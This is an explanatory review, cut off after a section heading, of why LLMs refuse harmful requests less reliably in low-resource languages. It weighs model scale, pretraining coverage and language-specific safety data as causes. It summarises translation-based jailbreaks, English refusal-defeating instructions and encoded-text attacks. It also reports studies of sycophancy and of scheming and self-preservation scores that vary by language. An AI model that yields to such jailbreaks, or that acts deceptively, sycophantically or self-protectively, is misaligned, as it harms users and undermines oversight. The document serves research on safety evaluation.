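# Language-specific data versus model scale as causes of multilingual safety gaps

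## What a multilingual safety gap is and what could cause it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are trained to refuse certain requests, but how reliably they do so depends on the language of the request. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT in four languages how to hide self-harm from other people. ChatGPT declined in English and Chinese but tended to give an unsafe answer in Thai and Swahili.

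A multilingual safety gap is the difference between the rate of harmful answers in one language, or group of languages, and the rate in English or other high-resource languages. High-resource languages have a lot of digital text to train on, while low-resource languages have little. The gap affects people who write to a chatbot in their own language and get less protection than an English speaker would. It also gives anyone with a translation tool a way around the chatbot's refusals.

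Researchers have documented the gap many times but still disagree about its cause. A model may have a weak command of Swahili, in which case the problem should disappear in larger and better-trained models. Its developers may never have trained it on refusals in Swahili. Or refusal may depend on a single internal mechanism, shared by all languages, that requests in Swahili often fail to activate.

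### Where each language enters the training

Developers train a chatbot in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word or piece of a word in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Most of what a model can do in a language comes from this stage, so it matters how much ordinary text in that language the model saw (its pretraining coverage). The amount varies widely between languages. Researchers usually gauge it by a language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the text for most models. Deng and colleagues call a language high-resource if it makes up more than 1 per cent of the archive, low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1 per cent, and medium-resource in between. The low-resource category is very broad. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) gives shares of 0.0095 per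 cent for Swahili, 0.0011 per cent for Zulu and 0.0007 per cent for Xhosa, so Swahili has roughly fourteen times as much text as Xhosa, although both count as low-resource.

A model that has only been pretrained refuses few harmful requests in any language. In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) tested the pretrained version of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Excluding irrelevant answers, 77.4 per cent of its answers to harmful requests were harmful in five high-resource languages, and 80.4 per cent in five low-resource ones.

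Refusals come from two later stages. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts paired with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers. Some pairs show a harmful request followed by a refusal. In preference training, people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its behavior before this stage. Safety training is the part of these two stages that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones.

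The mix of languages is much narrower here than in pretraining. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the large developers' industry body, describes safety training as weakest in lower-resource languages. A language can therefore have enough pretraining text for a model to write it passably but be almost absent from the other two stages.

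In Llama 2 the gap opened after pretraining. Meta's finished chat version gave harmful answers at rates of 35.6 per cent in the high-resource languages and 57.0 per cent in the low-resource ones, again excluding irrelevant answers. The difference had grown from 3 percentage points to 21. These figures don't show whether missing safety data caused the gap. The model may instead have seen too little Hausa or Igbo in pretraining for any safety training to carry over.

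### The first measurements

*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023), the study that drew most attention to the problem, tested only GPT-4, in the version OpenAI released in June 2023. Yong, Menghini and Bach used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, an English test set, into twelve languages. They translated GPT-4's answers back into English and labelled each by hand as engaging with the request, refusing it or unclear. GPT-4 engaged with 0.96 per cent of the requests in English, 53.08 per cent in Zulu, 43.08 per cent in Scots Gaelic, 28.85 per cent in Hmong and 15.96 per cent in Guarani. In each of the other eight languages, it engaged with at most 14 per cent.

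The figure people usually quote from this work, 79 per cent, is the share of requests that GPT-4 engaged with in at least one of the four low-resource languages. This is a fair measure of what a persistent attacker could get, but it is not the success rate for any one language. Counted the same way, the result for the high-resource group rises to 10.96 per cent, although no language in that group exceeded 6.54 per cent on its own.

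Deng and colleagues, working in the same month, used fewer requests and more careful translations. Native speakers translated their 315 harmful requests into nine languages, three at each resource level. GPT-4 judged the answers, after a pilot in which its verdicts agreed closely with those of human raters. ChatGPT's share of unsafe answers rose from 4.34 per cent in the high-resource languages to 11.32 in the medium and 14.92 in the low. GPT-4's rose from 3.60 to 4.13 and 10.16. These results are the source of the common statement that low-resource languages are about three times as risky as high-resource ones. The multiples are 3.4 for ChatGPT and 2.8 for GPT-4.

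ChatGPT's low-resource average is high mostly because of Bengali, at 28.25 per cent. Swahili, at 7.94 per cent, and Javanese, at 8.57, were both well below Thai, a medium-resource language, at 18.10. So the amount of web text in a language predicts the gap only loosely, at least in this sample of nine languages.

The two studies tested the same version of GPT-4, but one found 53 per cent in Zulu and the other found 10 per cent for low-resource languages as a group. Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of languages. Both teams tested Bengali and got nearly the same result (13.27 per cent for Yong and colleagues, 12.7 for Deng and colleagues). But Yong and colleagues classed Bengali as mid-resource, using a classification that also counts labelled data, while Deng and colleagues classed it as low-resource. Any comparison of "low-resource" results across studies has this problem.

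*All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023), the third study, found a gap in widely spoken languages too. Its test has 2,800 items in each of ten such languages. ChatGPT gave unsafe responses to 1.0 per cent of items in English and an average of 15.9 per cent in the other nine languages, including 13.7 per cent in French and 14.7 per cent in German. The items cover insults, bias and bad advice as well as requests for dangerous instructions, so the results are hard to compare with those of the other two studies.

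These results all come from models that developers have long since replaced. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro among them, on harmful requests in English and Korean, and the answers were consistently less harmful in Korean. Those requests included tricks meant to defeat refusals. Without the tricks, the closed models' answers were still slightly less harmful in Korean, but the open models' answers were more harmful in Korean. Korean is a medium-resource language by Deng's cut-offs, though, and the gap persists in languages with less text. On the requests in *LSR* (2026), a benchmark written directly in four West African languages, refusal falls from about 90 per cent in English to between 35 and 55 per cent. Models of similar size also differ. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) gave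 models a tool and looked separately at the replies in which they did not use it. In those replies, Google's Gemma-4-31B answered harmful requests directly in 1.7 to 24.5 per cent of cases, depending on the language, and most often in Igbo. Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-27B gave no harmful answer of this kind in any of the seven languages.

### How researchers score the answers

Studies of the gap use several different measures, and they can rank the same languages in different orders.

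The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer. The compliance rate is the share that the model does not refuse, whether or not the answer is useful. A garbled reply counts toward the compliance rate but not the attack success rate. For this reason, *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which compares refusals of 100 harmful requests in English and Somali, reports its main result as a gap in explicit refusals rather than a rate of harmful compliance.

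Shen and colleagues handle nonsense by sorting answers into three bins. A harmful answer engages with the request and supplies harmful content; a harmless one recognises the intent and refuses; an irrelevant one misses the point. From these they compute two rates:

harmful rate = harmful ÷ (harmful + harmless)

following rate = 1 − (irrelevant ÷ all answers)

In one study, GPT-4 had a harmful rate of 0 to 2 per cent in nine high-resource languages and 25 to 38 per cent in the low-resource ones. Its instruction-following rate was 98 per cent or more in the high-resource languages and 65 to 82 per cent in the low-resource ones.

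The GPT-4 labels from Yong and colleagues show how much the choice matters. If "unclear" stands in for "irrelevant" (a rough match, since their label also covers some vague but relevant replies), the same answers yield all four measures:

| Language | Attack success rate | Compliance rate | Harmful rate | Following rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 100% |
| Zulu | 53.1% | 82.9% | 75.6% | 70.2% |
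| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 54.8% | 48.8% | 88.3% |
| Hmong | 28.8% | 95.4% | 86.2% | 33.5% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 81.7% | 46.6% | 34.2% |

Zulu has the highest attack success rate, about twice that of Hmong. Hmong has the highest harmful rate because GPT-4 almost never refused in Hmong, though most of its answers were incoherent. Weak language ability lowers the attack success rate and means that the harmful rate for Hmong is based on only a third of the answers.

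A model could score perfectly on all of this by refusing everything, so researchers also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Lee and colleagues pair every harmful request with a benign one on a similar topic and report the share of benign requests that the model refuses. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) also reports refusal of both harmful and harmless requests, for three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and 23 languages. Refusal of harmful requests fell from 87.9 per cent in high-resource languages to 43.9 per cent in low-resource ones. In the low-resource languages, the models refused an average of only 9.8 per cent of harmless requests, so they still refused harmful requests far more often than harmless ones.

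### Percentage points and ratios

Whether the gap is measured as a difference or a ratio can also reverse a conclusion about progress. Suppose an older model gives harmful answers to 40 per cent of requests in a low-resource language and 20 per cent in English, while its successor gives them to 9 per cent and 3 per cent. The difference has shrunk from 20 percentage points to 6, but the ratio has grown from twice the English rate to three times. Speakers of the low-resource language are much safer than before, but further behind English speakers in relative terms. A claim that the gap "shrank" or "grew" therefore means little unless it specifies the measure.

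Something like this happens in the 2023 data. In a second test, Deng and colleagues added to each request an English instruction designed to defeat refusals. This raised ChatGPT's unsafe rate from 0.63 to 72.06 per cent in English, and from 10.19 to 80.92 per cent on average in the other nine languages. The gap barely changed, from 9.6 to 8.9 percentage points, but the ratio fell from 16 to 1.1.

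Ratios are also unstable when the English rate is close to zero. ChatGPT's English rate of 0.63 per cent comes from two unsafe answers out of 315. Its low-resource rate is 24 times as high, but one more unsafe answer in English would have reduced the ratio to 16.

### Three candidate causes

Three things could plausibly produce the gap, and writers often run them together.

One possible cause is scale, the number of parameters in a model. Larger models generally learn more from the same text, so a small amount of Yoruba might be enough for a large model but not for a small one. A second is pretraining coverage, the amount of Yoruba text in the pretraining data. Both affect safety through language competence, which is how well the model understands and writes the language. The third is the amount of safety training in Yoruba, which could be zero even if the model is fluent.

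In principle, researchers could test the effects of scale, language coverage and safety data separately. Any difference in the safety gap between a small and a large model trained on identical data comes from scale. Any change in the gap after adding ordinary Yoruba text, but no Yoruba refusals, comes from coverage. Any change after adding only Yoruba refusals comes from safety data.

The causes may have opposite effects. Yong and colleagues stress that GPT-4 was good enough at low-resource languages to produce harmful content in them, and they attribute the failure to safety training that did not extend as far as the model's abilities. If they are right, adding text without adding safety training could widen the gap, because a model that cannot follow a request can do little harm by answering it. Shen and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion and attribute the problem to the shortage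 of low-resource text in pretraining. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, lists both uneven pretraining coverage and a shortage of native-language preference data among the causes.

Outside a controlled experiment, the causes are hard to separate, mainly because they usually occur together. A language with a lot of text on the web usually has more users, more annotators and more commercial value, so it tends to get more safety training as well. A new model generation typically changes size, data and safety training together. GPT-4's lower unsafe rate in the low-resource languages in Deng's study (10.16 per cent, against 14.92 for ChatGPT) is therefore no evidence about scale in particular.

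In the same study, SeaLLM-v2, a model for Southeast Asian languages, had unsafe rates of 4.44 per cent in Thai and 2.86 per cent in Vietnamese, lower than those of both ChatGPT and GPT-4. In Bengali and Swahili, which were not among its target languages, the rates were 26.03 and 30.48 per cent. Deng and colleagues attribute the lower rates to safety tuning in the target languages. But the developers of SeaLLM-v2 had also given it extra pretraining in those languages, so we can't tell from this comparison which of the two lowered the rates.

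Better disclosure would help, but developers disclose little. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) examined 24 top-ranking models whose developers had published a system report. Twenty of the models supported a wide range of languages, but only five of the reports mentioned safety training and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures) in more than one language. Developers disclose pretraining mixtures even less often, so Aziz and colleagues, like Deng's team before them, use each language's share of Common Crawl instead.

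That substitute can be misleading. Chinese counts as high-resource by the Common Crawl cut-off, but Wang and colleagues report that it made up 0.13 per cent of Llama 2's pretraining data. That share would put it near the bottom of the medium band for that model. Llama 2's pretraining share is public, but Meta did not disclose which languages the safety data for the chat version contained.

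## The case that the gap comes from weak command of the language

A model has to understand a request to recognise it as harmful and refuse it. If its Igbo is weak, it may gather that the user wants instructions but miss what they are for. It then fails to recognise the request as one of the kind it learned to refuse in English. If the safety gap comes from this failure of comprehension, a model with better Igbo would refuse harmful requests in Igbo too, even if it had been trained on no Igbo examples of refusals.

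Other skills transfer this way. *RELIC* (Ghosal, Singh and colleagues, 2025) cites two 2024 studies in which reward models trained on English preferences also worked in other languages, though mostly in fairly well-resourced ones. If the ability to judge which answers are better can transfer from English to another language, refusal might too.

One weakness of this argument is that answering a request also takes understanding. A model with poor Igbo should therefore give harmful answers only in a middle range of ability, where it knows enough to help but too little to see the harm. Below that range, its answers should be useless. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) found that in ten African languages, models often failed to help with unsafe prompts because their replies were linguistically inadequate, not because they refused.

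### Scale or coverage

The argument has two versions. In the scale version, a little Igbo text is enough if the model is sufficiently large. In the coverage version, the shortage of Igbo text is itself the problem, and no increase in model size can make up for text missing from the training data.

Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) defend the coverage version, which they call the pretraining bottleneck, in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. They reject the scale version, whose supporters rely on scaling laws, the finding that performance improves predictably with model size, data and computing power. Lucas and colleagues object that safety tests are mostly in English, so researchers will mostly notice improvements in English, and that scaling amplifies whatever is already plentiful.

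The experiment most people cite for the coverage version used only one model size. Some later training experiments, such as *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), compare two sizes of Llama model.

### GPT-4 in nine low-resource languages

That experiment comes from a January 2024 paper by Shen and colleagues, and its models are now very old. They tested GPT-4 first. They translated the AdvBench requests with NLLB-1.3B, an open translation model, and translated GPT-4's answers back into English. GPT-4 then judged its own answers.

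The table below gives the results for each low-resource language. For comparison, high-resource languages averaged a harmful rate of 0.8 per cent and a following rate of 99.6 per cent. The last column is the product of the two rates, which is the share of all requests that received a harmful answer.

| Language | Harmful rate | Following rate | Harmful answers among all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
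| Igbo | 38% | 72% | 27% |
| Javanese | 34% | 79% | 27% |
| Hausa | 32% | 76% | 24% |
| Maori | 32% | 74% | 24% |
| Kamba | 28% | 65% | 18% |
| Luo | 28% | 75% | 21% |
| Urdu | 27% | 72% | 19% |
| Armenian | 26% | 82% | 21% |
| Halh Mongolian | 25% | 72% | 18% |
| Average | 30.0% | 74.1% | 22% |

Shen and colleagues give the low-resource figures as 35 and 80 per cent in their text, but the averages in their table are lower. Lucas and colleagues repeat the figures from the text.

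Both rates are worse in the low-resource group, which fits the language-competence view well. Within that group, though, the pattern disappears, and the correlation between the two rates across the nine languages is about 0.05. Kamba has the lowest following rate but a below-average harmful rate, while Javanese has the second-highest value on both. We wouldn't expect this if poor understanding were the only cause, but it doesn't refute the view, because nine languages are a small sample and the following rate is a crude measure of how well a model knows a language.

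### Training Llama 2 in ten languages

Shen and colleagues then tried to remove the gap by training the pretrained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on HH-RLHF, an English dataset of prompts, each with a pair of answers, one of which people had preferred. They used NLLB-1.3B to translate the dataset into the experiment's other languages. The high-resource languages were English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French, and the low-resource languages were Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian and Urdu.

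In the supervised fine-tuning, they merged the data in all ten languages and trained the model to reproduce ethical responses to harmful prompts. For reinforcement learning, they trained a multilingual reward model on the translated pairs. It gives each answer a score R, and training minimises

loss = −Σ log σ(R(prompt, preferred answer) − R(prompt, rejected answer))

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer's score rises above the rejected one's. The fine-tuned model then learned to maximise the average of

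R(prompt, answer) − β log(p_new(answer) ÷ p_old(answer))

where p_new and p_old are the probabilities of the answer under the model in training and under the fine-tuned model it started from. The number β sets the strength of the drift penalty.

Each cell below gives the high-resource average first and the low-resource average second, in per cent. The last row shows Meta's own chat version of the same model.

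| Model | Harmful rate | Following rate | Harmful answers among all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 77.4 / 80.4 | 33.0 / 24.8 | 25.3 / 19.9 |
| Translated fine-tuning | 57.4 / 70.6 | 37.8 / 28.2 | 21.8 / 19.9 |
| Translated reinforcement learning | 66.0 / 78.0 | 33.8 / 23.6 | 22.3 / 18.5 |
| Meta's chat model | 35.6 / 57.0 | 90.8 / 36.8 | 32.4 / 20.9 |

Fine-tuning lowered the harmful rate by 20.0 percentage points in the high-resource languages and 9.8 in the low-resource ones. Reinforcement learning lowered it by 11.4 and 2.4 points. The high-resource figures here are calculated from the paper's rates before and after training, because the reductions it prints are 3 points larger than those rates imply. The gap between the two groups was 3 points before safety training and grew to about 13 after fine-tuning and 12 after reinforcement learning.

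Shen and colleagues also trained models on safety data in a single language. English fine-tuning halved the harmful rate in English, from 86 to 43 per cent, but left the average for low-resource languages about the same, at 81.6 per cent. Fine-tuning on Kamba data did not help even in Kamba, where the rate went from 74 to 75 per cent. This is the best evidence for the competence view, because training on Kamba refusals should have helped if the model had lacked only examples of them.

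### Why Shen and colleagues blame pretraining

Shen and colleagues argue by elimination that the gap "possibly" originates in pretraining, although it opened only after that stage. Their safety data was balanced across languages, so an imbalance in that data can't explain the gap. Extra data in a low-resource language didn't help either. The pretraining data contained little text in these languages, so they suggest that the model never learned enough for safety training to build on. They also point out that the low-resource following rate was already lower in the pretrained model.

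Shen and colleagues ran one direct test, using ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with further pretraining on multilingual text. After the same translated fine-tuning, ALMA's harmful rate in the low-resource languages was 68.2 per cent, against 70.6 for ordinary Llama 2. They count this as evidence that more multilingual pretraining helps. But the high-resource rate also fell by 2.4 points, from 57.4 to 55.0, so the gap stayed at 13.2 points. They don't report how much Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian or Urdu the extra text contained, so the test provides little evidence either way on whether covering those languages narrows the gap.

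The elimination argument has problems too. The pretrained model's nearly equal refusal rates across languages are weak evidence about the cause of the gap, because a model that refuses almost nothing can't have much of a gap in refusals. A gap from any cause would become visible only after safety training had begun.

A more serious problem is that the quality of the training data probably differed between languages, even though the quantity was balanced. Machine translation is usually worse in languages with little text, and the experiment used it for the training data, the test requests and the answers. Shen and colleagues acknowledge the noise in their measurements, but noise in the training data matters more for their conclusion, because a model may learn nothing from a garbled Kamba refusal, however good its command of Kamba. The failure of translated safety data is therefore compatible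 with the opposite view, that these languages lack good safety data. Azime and colleagues, whose annotators reviewed the translations, report that fine-tuning can substantially improve safety in African languages.

The results for individual languages don't match coverage either. Translated fine-tuning cut the harmful rate in Hausa by 20 points, from 89 to 69 per cent, compared with 17 points in Chinese, 16 in Portuguese, 8 in French and 1 in Kamba. Chinese makes up a tiny share of Llama 2's pretraining data, yet its harmful rate fell about as much as that of Portuguese, and Meta's chat model followed 92 per cent of requests in Chinese. If coverage limits safety training, a very small share of the data can evidently be enough.

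Meta's chat model also poses a difficulty for this explanation. It had the same pretraining as the models that Shen and colleagues trained, yet its harmful rate in the low-resource languages was more than 13 points below their best result. Llama 2's pretraining therefore did not prevent a larger improvement, which Meta achieved through better or more extensive safety training, in whatever languages it used.

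The gap appears only when irrelevant answers are left out. As a share of all requests, harmful answers were more common in the high-resource languages for every version of the model. For Meta's chat model, the share was 32.4 per cent, against 20.9 per cent in the low-resource languages. Only roughly a quarter to a third of the low-resource answers were relevant enough to count towards the harmful rates. This supports the view that Llama 2 had a poor command of these languages, though here too that made harmful answers less common.

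An experiment on a single model with 7 billion parameters can't show anything about scale, and the machine-translated data makes it hard to tell whether the pretraining or the safety data caused the problem. The experiment does show that adding translated refusals is not a reliable fix.

### Reward models that guess

Shen and colleagues had a more specific explanation for the failure of reinforcement learning. They measured how often their reward model scored the better of two answers higher. It did so in 63.3 per cent of cases in the high-resource languages and 49.4 per cent in the low-resource ones, about the same as guessing. A technique meant to strengthen the reward model raised these figures only to 65.9 and 49.9. Reinforcement learning in Igbo or Kamba was therefore rewarding answers more or less at random. This can't be the full explanation, because supervised fine-tuning uses no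 reward model and also worked less well in those languages.

Lucas and colleagues base much of their case on these numbers. They state that reward models perform at chance in low-resource languages "regardless of model scale", and that more computing power would therefore only optimise noise. But they acknowledge that the figure comes primarily from Shen and colleagues and needs replication. A result from one reward model of 7 billion parameters does not support a claim about every scale.

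Their other source for the claim doesn't support it. *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) tested 25 reward models in 23 languages. Accuracy was lower than in English, but well above chance for the better models. GPT-4 Turbo, used as a judge, scored between 81.9 per cent in Persian and 85.2 in French, and the lowest score in any language among the ten best models was 57.5. Newer models of modest size do at least as well. In *mR3* (Anugraha, Hung and colleagues, 2025), Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters averaged 84.5 and 86.6 per cent on the same benchmark before any special training. However, none of the benchmark's languages is as poorly resourced as Igbo or Kamba. Gureja and colleagues also found that accuracy was higher when the translations were better, which strengthens the suspicion that bad translations explain part of the 49.4 per cent.

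Ghosal and colleagues provide better evidence for the claim. They tested two reward models in four Indian languages, Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia, using translations they had corrected by hand. For a question about hot-wiring cars, the larger model, with 8 billion parameters, scored the safe answer higher in English and Hindi but the unsafe one higher in Bodo. Across the four languages and three sets of preferences, it was right 52.4 per cent of the time on average, and the 3-billion-parameter model was right 52.9 per cent of the time. These results confirm that reward models can be close to guessing in languages with very little text, but they don't isolate the effect of size because the two models come from different developers.

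The same study gives a reason to doubt that pretraining sets a hard limit. Ghosal and colleagues trained a system to pick examples from related languages, such as Hindi, and added them to the reward model's prompt. They needed some labelled Santali data to train this system. With the examples, the larger model's accuracy on safety preferences in Santali rose from 43.8 to 67.9 per cent, without further pretraining or any other change to its weights.

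A reward model that ranks answers correctly can still score the same content higher in some languages than in others. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, gave eight evaluators the same content in 23 languages. The evaluators often ranked more than 90 per cent of the pairs correctly, yet the reward models among them gave higher scores in languages with less text (the rank correlation was −0.81). This matters when a developer sets one cut-off for all languages. One reward model ranked 93 per cent of pairs correctly in English and 87 per cent in Ukrainian, but with a single cut-off it accepted 23 per cent of the English answers and 67 per cent of the Ukrainian ones.

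Zhou and colleagues suspected that uncertainty inflates the scores, and evaluators did tend to give higher scores to text they were less certain about, which fits the competence view. But the language still predicted the score after controlling for uncertainty, so weak command accounts for only part of the bias. The review *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites Fu and Liu's finding that, in 25 languages, neither multilingual training nor model scale directly improved the consistency of judges across languages. This finding fits poorly with both versions of the view.

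Lucas and colleagues also ran their own experiment, using dialects of English to avoid the problem of translation. They tested 20 safety classifiers, models that label content as harmful or harmless, on standard American English and 50 other dialects. Accuracy was 82.8 per cent on standard American English and averaged 67.1 per cent on the other dialects. Fine-tuning on dialect data almost eliminated the overall difference, although the rate of missed harmful content was still about 6 percentage points higher for six dialects. Lucas and colleagues treat this remaining gap as support for the pretraining bottleneck. The more obvious reading is that training on the right data removed most of the gap without any new pretraining, at least where the model was already fairly good at the language.

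### Tokenizers and fragmented words

How a model splits up words may also affect how well it understands a language. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Developers usually build the list from the most frequent strings in a body of text, so common English words get their own tokens, while words in rarer languages are split into fragments. Tokenizer fertility is the average number of tokens per word. If a tokenizer turns 10 English words into 12 tokens, its fertility for that sentence is 1.2. If the Odia translation also has 10 words but becomes 60 tokens, the fertility is 6, and the model has to assemble each word from fragments that carry little meaning on their own.

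Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, connect fertility with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whatever the facts. They tested six models with 7 to 24 billion parameters in 38 languages. The models wrote nothing. For each prompt, Shah and colleagues supplied one answer that agreed with the user and one that declined or disagreed, and computed

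score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ log P(token, given the prompt and the earlier tokens)

for each, where N is the number of tokens in the answer. If the agreeing answer had the higher score, they counted the response as sycophantic. A model with no preference would come out at about 50 per cent. The lowest tier in the results contains five languages that are almost absent from the usual instruction-tuning data: Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia.

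| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Lowest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

Sarvam-M is the largest of the six models, and its developers designed it for Indian languages, which make up most of the low-resource tier. It was slightly less sycophantic in that tier than in the high-resource languages, but its sycophancy rate nearly tripled in the lowest tier. Its size did not prevent the increase in languages outside its training. Shah and colleagues conclude that coverage and tokenizer efficiency, rather than parameter count, drive the failures.

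Shah and colleagues also found the gap between the highest and lowest tiers to be about as large on neutral topics as on safety-critical ones. For Mistral 7B, it was 29.0 points on neutral topics and 28.8 on safety-critical ones. They present this as a failure of safety training, but it also supports the competence view. If missing safety data were the main cause, the gap should be wider on topics such as crime and drug use, where safety training normally has the most effect. Many agreement rates in the lowest tier are also close to 50 per cent, as they might be if a model didn't understand the prompts and guessed. Guessing can't explain every result, however, since several models agreed with more than 70 per cent of the safety-critical prompts in languages such as Khmer and Lao.

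The evidence on fertility is correlational, although Shah and colleagues describe it as causal. The correlations are strong in general-purpose models such as Mistral and Qwen and absent in Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M. Fertility also depends on how much text a language has, so it is hard to separate from coverage. It is measured as tokens per space-separated word. Khmer, Lao and Burmese don't put spaces between words, so the measure is inflated for these three of the five languages in the lowest resource tier. A regression that adds language family and script to the resource tier explains much more of the variation, but with 10 families and 18 scripts for 38 languages, it would fit well almost regardless of whether family and script matter.

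The conclusion about parameter count also goes too far. The six models differ in their data, tokenizers and tuning as well as in size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of scale. Shah and colleagues expect that models with 70 or 405 billion parameters might cope better with unfamiliar languages, but they did not test this.

### Scheming scores and estimated coverage

*LLM Scheming Inversely Scales with Pretraining Language Coverage* (Truong, Panda and colleagues, 2026) reports a link between pretraining coverage and another kind of misbehavior, scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate. One language model held conversations with Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B in six languages, and another scored the transcripts from 1 to 10 on five behaviors, including deception and self-preservation. The average score was about 2.07 in English and Chinese and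 2.77 in Spanish, Portuguese, Arabic and Vietnamese, or 34.2 per cent higher.

This is thin support for the coverage version. Alibaba doesn't publish the language shares of its training data, so Truong and colleagues estimated them and could only divide the languages into two groups. Their lower group includes Spanish and Portuguese, which most other studies call high-resource. Much of the difference between the groups comes from the self-preservation category, where Spanish, Portuguese and Vietnamese scored between 2.6 and 4.4 and Arabic, English and Chinese scored 1.0. Without that category, the difference falls to about 18 per cent. A single model did all the scoring, and Zhou and colleagues' results show that scores from such judges can change with the language. Truong and colleagues also suggest that safety training may be concentrated in English and Chinese, in which case a lack of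 safety data in the other four languages could produce the same scores.

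## The case that safety must be taught in each language

A chatbot that writes good Swahili may still answer harmful requests in it if nobody trained it on refusals in Swahili. Deng and colleagues attributed their 2023 results to safety tuning that does not properly cover the many languages models learn in pretraining. If they are right, improving a chatbot's Swahili will not fix the problem and may make it worse.

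### Mismatched generalisation

The general argument comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposes two reasons why safety training fails. The first, competing objectives, arises because developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones, so a request can bring these aims into conflict. This can happen in any language. The second, mismatched generalisation, bears directly on the language gap. Pretraining covers far more varied text than safety training, so a model learns abilities that no safety example covered. When a request depends on one of these abilities, the model can follow it, but its training to refuse may not carry over.

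Wei and colleagues illustrated the idea with encoded text, English requests written as strings of unfamiliar characters. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not read it, and in one version of the test 91 per cent of its replies were unclear. The newer GPT-4 could read it and followed the encoded instructions with fewer safeguards. Wei and colleagues concluded that some weaknesses appear only once a model is capable enough, and that scaling up can make the mismatch worse unless developers also extend safety training. They proposed "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model.

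Wei and colleagues list translation as another case of the same mismatch, but encoded text is an extreme example. Safety training probably contains nothing like it, whereas French and English share names, borrowed words and many topics. GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 Turbo in ways other than size. So the result shows that a model can follow requests in a form in which it hasn't learned to refuse them, but it doesn't show that this happens in Swahili.

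### How a better model could do more harm

If refusals come only from safety training, a larger model should have a higher attack success rate in a language that its safety training left out. The attack success rate is the share of requests that get a relevant answer (the following rate) multiplied by the share of those answers that are harmful (the harmful rate). A larger model's better command of the language raises the following rate, and nothing lowers the harmful rate to compensate.

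GPT-4's results in Hmong, from the 2023 study by Yong, Menghini and Bach, show how large the effect could be. The following rate was 33.5 per cent and the harmful rate 86.2 per cent, so the attack success rate was about 29 per cent. If a successor understood every request in Hmong but refused the same share of the requests it understood, its attack success rate would be 86 per cent. With English still at 1 per cent, the gap would grow from 28 percentage points to 85, even though the model was no worse at refusing. The harmful rate would have to fall by two-thirds just to keep the attack success rate in Hmong at 29 per cent.

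The competence view predicts this kind of fall, so the main question is whether the rate of harmful responses drops on its own as the instruction-following rate rises, or only when someone adds safety data.

One of Deng's experiments fits the prediction that better understanding could do harm. When the team translated their English instruction for defeating refusals into the language of each request, ChatGPT's average unsafe rate fell from 80.92 to 58.66 per cent, with the largest drops in low-resource languages. They suspect that ChatGPT did not fully understand the translated instruction. If so, its weak command of those languages was limiting harmful answers, and a more fluent model would give more of them.

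Their comparison of ChatGPT with GPT-4 had mixed results. For plain requests, the gap between English and the average of the nine other languages shrank from 9.6 to 5.0 percentage points. With the English instruction added, the gap grew from 8.9 to 12.5 points, because GPT-4 improved slightly more in English. GPT-4 was a new generation of model, so neither change is much evidence about the effect of scale.

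Upadhayay and Behzadan ran a more direct test, described in a review by Lemofouet and colleagues. They fine-tuned safety-trained models on new or invented languages, and the models became less safe even when the added text was entirely harmless. We would expect this from mismatched generalisation, although extra fine-tuning in any language may have had the same effect.

### How little safety data exists outside English

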